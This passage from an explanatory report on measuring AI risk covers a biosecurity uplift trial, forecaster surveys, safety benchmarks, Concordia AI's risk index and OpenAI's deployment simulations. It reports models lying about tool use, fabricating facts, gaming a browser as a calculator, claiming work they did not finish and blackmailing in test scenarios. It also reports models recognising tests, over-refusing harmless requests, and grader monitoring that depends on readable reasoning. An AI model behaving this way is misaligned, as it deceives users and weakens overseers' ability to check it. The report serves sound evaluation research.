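*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) questions that reading. The team, from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at one core task in which participants first had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of those succeeded at the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical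 work.

The notebooks showed that many people had requested several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded. Twelve of them did, or 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. The true figure may be lower, since people who chose the right materials and method may also have been better at laboratory work.

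If bad advice caused many of the failures, a model that gives good advice could raise the success rate without anyone becoming more skilful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better.

Other SecureBio staff go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. One result of the trial supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it with no AI and no teacher. SecureBio makes the VCT, so it has some stake in whether exam scores matter, but its count of who used which materials can be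 checked against the notebooks.

### How forecasters reacted

Before the results were known, FRI asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

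| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest off. The ranking is different for uplift, which is the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they expected AI to make the least difference. Their ratio of 1.3 is almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks. With only 17 virologists, that may be luck, but it shows that a forecaster can misjudge the success rates and still be roughly right about the effect of AI.

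FRI also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

That median is surprisingly low given the 2025 study. FRI ran this second survey after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists on the VCT. The experts in the earlier study had estimated that the risk would then be about 1.5%. The second survey had different participants, and some may have counted on safeguards or not known about o3's result. But if people really believed that passing the VCT multiplies the risk by five, one would expect some sign of that in the second survey.

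Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are modest, given that most of the forecasters had expected AI to at least double the success rate. Some may have thought that newer models would soon make the result out of date, or that novices' performance in a laboratory is weak evidence about who would cause an epidemic.

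The forecasters also had to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. This table shows how their median forecast of an outbreak depended on the imagined result. The last column gives the elasticity, the percentage change in risk for each 1% change in the success rate, calculated from the first row.

| Novices who succeed with AI in the repeat trial | Median forecast of an outbreak | Implied elasticity |
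|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.64 |

Parry and colleagues summarise the second row as a fivefold uplift, since only 5% succeed without AI, that goes with a doubling of the risk. Using those rounded numbers, the elasticity is

ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.69 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.43

This is simple arithmetic, not a figure that FRI published. It assumes a constant elasticity, so that any doubling of uplift would raise the risk by about 35%. The table suggests that the elasticity isn't constant. When the success rate doubles from 25% to 50%, the forecast nearly doubles too, an elasticity of about 0.9. Forecasters seem to have thought that a further doubling matters more once many novices can do the work.

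With the trial's estimated uplift of 1.32 on the core tasks, this formula gives a rise in risk of about 13%, and the estimate's interval gives a range from a 15% fall to a 44% rise. But the exponent of 0.43 describes what forecasters believe, and nobody has observed how outbreaks respond to uplift. The same forecasters had just overestimated the result of an eight-week trial, and a single year without an outbreak would hardly test their forecasts for 2028.

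The forecasters agreed more closely in the second round. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's result and to the forecasters seeing one another's forecasts. Only the trial's result is new evidence about the world, and the narrower range of forecasts doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

The two panels gave similar estimates of the risk if laboratory skill became widespread. The 2025 experts put it at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza, and the later panel put it at 1.3% if half of novices completed the core tasks. This agreement is more reassuring than the forecasts tied to an exam score, which looked much less dependable.

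### Newer models

No one has yet published a trial of this kind with novices using 2026 models. Active Site planned a follow-up for later in the year. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected a median success rate with AI of 7% in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They could be underestimating AI, as the earlier panel did on the VCT.

The best evidence on newer models comes from tests with more skilled people or with no people. Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped biologists with doctorates work much faster and write better plans for complex virology experiments than they could with the internet alone, but every plan still contained errors that would have made it fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that the models tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas, according to Hindustan Times.

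*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents can decide which experiment to do next. The researchers built 20 tasks from real records in drug discovery and genomics, gave the agents the information the scientists had at the time, and compared the agents' choices with the laboratory's decisions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents understood earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. A novice, unlike an expert, probably couldn't supply such a hint.

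These results come from a company's preprint that covers few tasks, and the choice a laboratory made isn't always the only good one. Still, they point to an ability that troubleshooting questions hardly test. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its new benchmark of routine laboratory work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that real experiments fail, produce ambiguous images and contradict one another, while existing benchmarks rely on images chosen for scientific papers.

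Trials on people may never keep up with the models. In the six months Active Site took to publish its results, companies released four new frontier models with better biological abilities. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, more than cost. It also recommends pilot studies of how AI helps experts. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees may gain more from AI than novices do. If she is right, even a trial large enough to measure precisely how much AI helps novices could miss the most important change in risk.

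### Intent and access to materials

Some critics think the VCT measures knowledge when knowledge was never the main limit on the risk. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, and those who do need materials, equipment and a place to work without being caught. The trial gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so even a large uplift there would not remove these obstacles.

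The model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) can be used to test the argument with numbers. It covers attacks by individuals or very small groups and has a separate term for intent. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the laboratory trial, estimates that about 89,000 people could make a dangerous virus without being stopped, and that the yearly probability of an attack that causes an epidemic is 0.15%. If AI enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, he estimates that the number of capable people would rise to 981,000 and the yearly probability to about 1%.

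Low intent keeps both probabilities small, as the critics would expect, but AI can still multiply them, because a tiny share of a much larger group can be more people. The risk rises about sevenfold, compared with elevenfold for the number of capable people, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. He assumes this even after doubling their rate of attempts to account for the work becoming easier. Someone who thinks that nearly all would-be attackers lack the patience for months of laboratory work would choose a lower rate and get a smaller increase.

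These rates are mostly guesses because such attacks have been rare. Righetti's 90% range for the probability with AI is 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals his central estimate without AI. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower estimates, with medians of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

Someone who makes a virus out of curiosity or for legitimate research can start an outbreak without intending harm. FRI's second survey counted accidental releases as human-caused outbreaks, but Righetti's model leaves them out.

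The critics have a stronger argument about materials. In FRI's 2025 study, the median expert estimated that safeguards on AI models together with compulsory checks on DNA orders would remove about nine tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. The study's summary doesn't separate the effects of the two measures. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a report in *Science* listed by Homeland Security Newswire. If the rules work, the risk could fall even in a year when every new model sets a record on the VCT.

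## Safety benchmarks and risk indices

A higher score on a cyberattack or virology test is a warning that the model has become better at something dangerous. Developers usually present a higher score on a safety benchmark as good news. Most of these benchmarks test for good behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, avoiding stereotypes or telling the truth. But models improve on many tests just because they become more capable, and critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting that general improvement as progress in safety.

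### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety scores follow general capability. They measured capability with 14 ordinary benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They collected scores for 24 base models, trained only to predict text, and 22 chat or instruction models, trained further to follow instructions.

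The capability score combines the 14 results using principal component analysis, which gives more weight to tests that agree with many of the others. The weights are the entries of the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ, of the tests' correlation matrix. With m tests, the score captures a share λ/m of the variation between models. For two tests with a correlation of 0.8, λ is 1.8 and the share is 90%. For the 14 tests, the share was 72% among base models and 71% among chat models, which would mean a correlation of about 0.7 per pair if every pair were equally correlated. The score was also very strongly correlated with the computation used in training.

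They then correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The table gives some of the correlations for chat models. A positive number means that more capable models looked safer.

| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Judging correctly what people consider right or wrong | 0.80 |
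| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text-based games | 0.46 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 0.18 |
| CyberSecEval 2, prompt injection | Ignoring an attacker's planted instructions | −0.17 |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.73 |
| WMDP Bio | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.87 |

The correlations in the middle of the table are uncertain because, with 22 models, a correlation must be above roughly 0.42 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

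Training can change how a safety score correlates with capability. One part of CyberSecEval 2 measures whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks. More capable base models refused slightly less often (a correlation of −0.25), while more capable chat models refused more often (0.55). A correlation found in one generation of models may therefore not hold after developers change their training methods.

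A safety property can improve with capability and still matter. A model that knows more medicine will recommend fewer wrong doses, and patients benefit whether or not the developer was aiming at safety. Ren and colleagues agree that properties that improve with scale are still worth measuring, and they say a strong correlation with capability is a good outcome if the metric is meaningful. They mainly advise researchers to work on problems that more capable models won't solve by themselves.

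Greater capability improves some safety scores and worsens others, which is a larger problem for inferring risk. Chat models that did better on ETHICS also tended to know more about biological weapons, so someone who followed only ETHICS would have seen steady progress and missed the growth in that knowledge. A model can also know what people consider wrong and still help a user do it. The wrong-dose rate is more directly linked to harm than an ethics exam score is, even if both correlate equally well with capability.

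### Disagreement among safety benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those labelled with the same capability concept mostly rank models in a similar order, while those labelled with the same safety concept do not. This suggests that safety benchmarks don't all measure one property. They could still be well made, since a concept such as fairness may cover several separate properties.

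*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%. One of the three mostly reflects how strictly a model refuses. Models that score well on it also tend to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so safety scores partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

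*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer choosing a model for an AI agent could rely on one safety benchmark in place of another. The study ran four agent benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks had results for the same 18 models, and their rankings differed.

Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can judge the safety of an agent's actions from records of them, it labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. It was also among the weakest models on a test of scientific knowledge. An agent can get a good safety score on AgentHarm by refusing a task or by trying and failing, so Llama's score may partly reflect a lack of ability, and safety that depends on a lack of ability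 disappears when the model improves.

The scoring rule matters as well. R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches them all and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

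That beats five of the 21 models with usable answers, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The choice of metric also affects whether R-Judge seems to measure capability. Its correlation with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, is 0.71 when averaging accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when using accuracy on safe records alone.

Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can mislead. Among their first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

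After adjustment for scientific and general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated strongly (0.72) with scores on a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports using either score as evidence about compliance, but it provides little evidence about other dangers. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (−0.44).

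### A review of 210 benchmarks

Yu and colleagues studied how safety benchmarks are built. They searched the main machine-learning conferences and preprints for papers that introduce one, then recorded each benchmark's features, such as the kind of risk it covers and how it is scored. To settle the definitions, two of them first coded ten benchmarks separately and discussed their disagreements. Then one author coded each benchmark and another checked the result. They noticed no new patterns after about 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to be sure.

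That stopping rule is suited to finding the common problems but not to measuring their frequency precisely, and the paper describes its counts as indicative. It also defines safety broadly enough to include bias and privacy, so the percentages aren't specific to tests for catastrophic risks.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only risks that their designers had defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of failure, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one causes the failure. Only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. An AI system could score well on the other benchmarks and still pose a serious danger that the designers left out, much as the NRC's 2001 estimate for Davis-Besse left out the hole in the reactor lid.

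Pass-or-fail rates are the main or only metric in 166 benchmarks (79%). Under this scoring, a model that writes one insult in 100 tests can get the same score as a model that explains once how to make a nerve agent. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels, for example with earlier research or an industry standard. In the other 22, the levels are based on the designers' judgement or an AI model's ratings, or have no stated basis.

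### Failures multiplied by real requests

A failure rate also says nothing about how often users make the request in question. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

harmful answers per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT queries. Two rows of their main table don't fit the formula. For violence and extremism, the table lists 1,150 harmful answers per 100,000 queries, but only 790 of those queries were about either topic.

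A more detailed table in the appendix shows that the main table swaps both the refusal rates and the results for violence and sexual content, but matches the shares of real queries to the correct categories. The table below uses the appendix's refusal rates and gives the other figures per 100,000 queries.

| Category | Real requests | Refusal rate | Harmful answers, main table | Harmful answers, recalculated |
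|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 50 | 97.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 140 | 95.1% | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 790 | 84.8% | 1,150 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5,930 | 80.6% | 120 | 1,150 |

The error changes which category looks worst, but the argument for weighting still holds. Refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only about four percentage points, while the estimated number of harmful answers differs almost tenfold.

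This weighting can change how models rank on a total across categories, although Yu and colleagues write that it "preserves model rankings". It does preserve them within one category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number. In their figures for these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests on average and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%, which makes Opus look slightly safer. Weighted by real requests, however, Opus would give about 2,000 harmful answers per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370. Llama has the lower total only because it refused more of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common. It refused fewer requests than Opus in each of the other three categories.

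The formula treats all harmful answers as equally damaging, and weighting them by severity could reverse the ranking again. Opus would be the safer model if a harmful answer about violence, hate or self-harm did, on average, more than about 15 times as much damage as one with sexual content.

Yu and colleagues recognise this and add a severity factor in other examples. For their test of teenagers' mental-health questions, they asked experts to assign weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 to the four levels of a clinical scale. The most serious level therefore counts ten times as much as the mildest level with a nonzero weight. That range may suit a clinic, but a scale that also covered mass-casualty attacks would need a far wider one.

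Rare large losses can dominate an average even for ordinary harms. The $31,600 award in the copyright estimate described earlier is an average on a logarithmic scale, so it represents a typical case. Two standard deviations below and above it on that scale are awards of about $345 and $2.9 million. If awards followed a bell curve on that scale, their ordinary average would be about $400,000, and the expected liability would be about 13 times the published estimate.

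Exposure weighting works worst for rare, determined attackers. Suppose one query in ten million comes from someone seriously planning a chemical attack. A sample of a million queries would probably contain no such queries, so their estimated share would be zero and the formula would predict zero harmful answers, however badly the model did on the benchmark. The failure rate is also misleading because an attacker can try again. If a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time and each rewording has an independent chance of working, someone who tries 30 wordings has a 79% chance of getting an answer.

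For common failures the weighted estimate is useful, and a developer with access to real traffic can check it, as OpenAI did for deception.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tries to track catastrophic risks with a regular index. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began in 2025 with models from 15 leading developers. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. In each area, Concordia uses benchmarks to give every model a capability score and a safety score, then combines them into a Risk Index, which is high when capability is high and safety is weak.

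Concordia counts some of the tests that Ren and colleagues treated as safety benchmarks as measures of capability. For example, the best score on WMDP's cyber questions rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year. Concordia treats that as growing capability, while Ren and colleagues would treat it as declining safety. Both interpretations are bad news, but a reader has to know whether a test is meant to measure capability or safety before interpreting a higher score.

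In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that the highest risk index of any model had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Models that reason at length before answering were much more capable than others but about equally safe. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas. The indices of the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in every area except loss of control. The loss-of-control index of xAI's Grok rose sharply.

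A record high can never fall, so it would stay the same even if every new model were safer than the last. This makes some sense for models with open weights, because people can keep using a dangerous one after a safer one appears, but less sense for a model that its developer has withdrawn.

According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving by the first quarter of 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and then announced that the indices had risen "severalfold". Measuring how much of such a rise comes from the models would require scoring older models with the new version too.

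The percentages are also hard to interpret as changes in risk. An index that goes from 20 to 30 has risen by 50%, but if its designers had added 100 points to every model's index, the same rise would be about 8% and no ranking would change. A 50% rise in the index means 50% more risk only if zero means no risk and equal steps mean equal amounts of harm. Nobody has shown this for loss of control, where there are no past disasters to compare with the scores. Concordia uses a test of honesty as an early warning of loss of control, on the reasonable but untested assumption that a dishonest model is more likely to escape control.

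The safety scores also depend on which benchmarks go into them. On one test of harmful biology questions, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the prompts, but on another, only 15% did. An index built on the second test would show weaker safeguards for the same models.

### How weights change the ranking

Any index of this kind needs a rule for how much safety makes up for how much capability. One simple rule, invented here for illustration, is

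risk = capability × (1 − k × safety)

The weight k reflects how much one trusts the safety score. At k = 1, a model with a perfect safety score has a calculated risk of zero, and at k = 0, safeguards do not lower the calculated risk. Suppose model A has a capability score of 80 and refuses 90% of harmful requests, while model B has a capability score of 50 and refuses 70%.

| Weight on safety (k) | Risk of model A | Risk of model B | Riskier model |
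|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 15 | B |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 18.5 | B |
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 25.5 | A |
| 0.5 | 44 | 32.5 | A |

The ranking changes at a weight of about 0.81. It still depends on the weight if the scores are added instead of multiplied. If risk is a weighted average of capability and the share of harmful requests that a model answers, A is riskier than B only when capability has more than 40% of the weight.

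The right weight, k, depends on the threat. For someone who gives up after one refusal, k may be close to 1. It is lower for a skilled group that keeps trying, and close to 0 for anyone who can download a model and remove its safeguards. This affects how to interpret the low indices of the GPT and Claude models. Some of these models scored close to or above expert level on biology tests, so their low biological indices presumably depend on high safety scores, like model A's.

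Concordia also publishes a list that requires no such weight. It includes each model for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. A model that is more capable and less safe than another ranks as riskier under every sensible weighting. Models A and B would both be on the list, because neither is both more capable and less safe than the other. The list doesn't show which of two such models is riskier, and it still depends on the benchmarks chosen for each score.

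Researchers could instead estimate the weights from experiments. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = β₁ × score 1 + β₂ × score 2 + …

The values of β would come from past uplift studies. Developers could then estimate the uplift from a slightly updated model without waiting months for a new trial, and test people again only as a spot check or when the prediction crosses a preset limit.

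Setting a risk index's weights from trial results would replace the designer's opinion with data, but it needs many more trials than exist. The Active Site trial in virology supplies only one data point, an overall uplift of about 1.4 with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Because capability benchmarks tend to rise together, working out which score should get the weight would also require many different models. Vaccaro and colleagues want future trials to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold uplift.

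## GPT-5 releases: predictions checked against real use

OpenAI compared test-based forecasts of how often four models in its GPT-5 series would misbehave with how often they did in real use. The misbehavior included writing hateful text and lying about having used a tool. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results. The study directly tests whether a change in a safety score predicts a change in what users encounter.

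### Replaying old conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, puts a new model into conversations that people have already had with an older one.

1. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
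4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replies for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast, which the researchers freeze.
5. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. They excluded conversations from business accounts, the API and the coding agent Codex, as well as any conversation with an attached file.

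The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, and only those for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes. OpenAI publicly registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. On April 20, after the release, it replaced them with forecasts from a more realistic simulation, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The "real" rates also come from a model's judgements. If the grader misses half of all lies in both the simulation and the real conversations, the forecast will look perfect even though both measured rates are half the true ones. The grader often has to read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to recognise deception. This works only while that reasoning reveals what the model intends.

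### Which way the rates moved

OpenAI already had a test set called Challenging Prompts, made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Its score is the share of unsafe answers. It covers nine of the content categories, so three new releases gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

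Results on Challenging Prompts sometimes moved in the opposite direction from real use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe answers to its sexual prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while disallowed sexual content in real conversations rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. The simulation's prediction for this change was also wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to prompts seeking help with violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real conversations nearly halved.

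Thirteen cases are too few to measure either method's accuracy well. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 64% to 99.8% for the simulation and about 25% to 81% for Challenging Prompts. They are not fully independent, because the same categories recur and some move together. For example, hate and extremism both rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4.

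In a case-by-case comparison, the simulation was right and Challenging Prompts wrong five times, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, a split as lopsided as five to nil would occur about 6% of the time. Three of those five cases concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to the Challenging Prompts, so the score couldn't change. That is a weakness in the test, but a different one from predicting a change in the wrong direction. Without those three cases the split is two to nil, which would happen by chance half the time.

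Four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two. The chance of getting all four right by tossing a coin is 1 in 16.

Before a release, nobody knows which rates will move by a factor of 1.5, so a developer has to act on all the predictions. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Both results are close to chance, perhaps because small changes often have little to do with the new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the models after release may explain part of that.

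### How large the rates were

Across the 20 categories and three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's predictions and the real rates. Using the real rates for GPT-5.2 as the prediction would have given 0.87.

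The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes, but the results did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error on the registered scoring rule was slightly larger (p = 0.66, where a result below 0.05 would usually count as evidence). It did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

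The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation partly predicted the fivefold rise in extremism, but its error on fabricated facts counted about 70 times as much in the average. A method could therefore score well while being useless for the rarest and most serious categories, or score badly despite predicting those categories well.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7, well below GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0. Instead, the real rate tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

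To find the cause of the forecast errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because both the conversations and the model matched real use, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the browser responds. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed a mismatch that they suspect was mainly responsible, and the accuracy of later forecasts can show whether they are right.

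The simulation did help reveal one new problem, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later audited a simulation of that release without specifying what to look for, they found the behaviour. It is the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in the period, so they have tested the audit's ability to find new problems only once.

The simulation's advantage over rates estimated from Challenging Prompts was not statistically significant with the original forecasts from before the release (p = 0.13), but it was with the blind forecasts of April 20 (p = 0.006). The researchers then found an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and correcting it gave p = 0.047. They say this result shouldn't count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. The estimates from Challenging Prompts were also easy to beat, since each came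 from a line fitted to only three earlier models.

OpenAI's researchers were studying their own company's models, so they had an interest in a good result. They also used their own grader and private conversations that outsiders can't examine. But they registered their hypotheses in advance, published the result that went against them, and corrected a typing error that had made the simulation look better than it was. OpenAI has continued to publish such estimates, including in its report on GPT-5.5.

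### Tests that look like tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so Williams and colleagues checked how recognisable their simulation was. They compared GPT-5.2 in real conversations, in simulated ones and in six groups of ordinary tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged the results.

| | Real conversations | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge takes the conversation for a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
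| Model's reasoning shows it thinks its alignment is under test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Model reasons about how it is overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The ordinary tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. Real users sometimes ask chatbots exam questions too, which explains many of the real conversations that the judge mistook for tests.

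The simulation is realistic because it contains the same everyday requests as real traffic, but those requests seldom give a model a chance to sabotage its developer or help with a mass-casualty attack. Evaluators invent such situations because they can't wait for them to occur, and the low figures in the table don't show that invented situations can be as convincing as the simulated traffic.

Replaying conversations is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its actions change files and other systems. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm researchers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the systems' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex. When the simulator had the original record, a copy of the code and similar aids, a judge comparing real and simulated versions side by side did no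 better than chance at identifying the real one. Without those aids, the judge identified it 88% of the time.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outsiders could run the same kind of simulation if they had suitable conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, replaying 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5 models. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, only modestly better than chance.

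In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that six kinds of misbehaviour closely connected with agents and tools, including false claims of completed work, had forecast errors about 37 times as large as the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats with models that had far fewer tools, so it contains few situations in which such misbehaviour could occur. This is a bad sign for predicting catastrophes, because many of them would involve an AI system acting on its own.

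Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.97). Ordinary chats might therefore provide some evidence about dangerous behaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that common failings such as invented facts may drive the Petri scores too. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Another OpenAI model gave nearly the same ranking, but it could share that bias.

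### Failures too rare to sample

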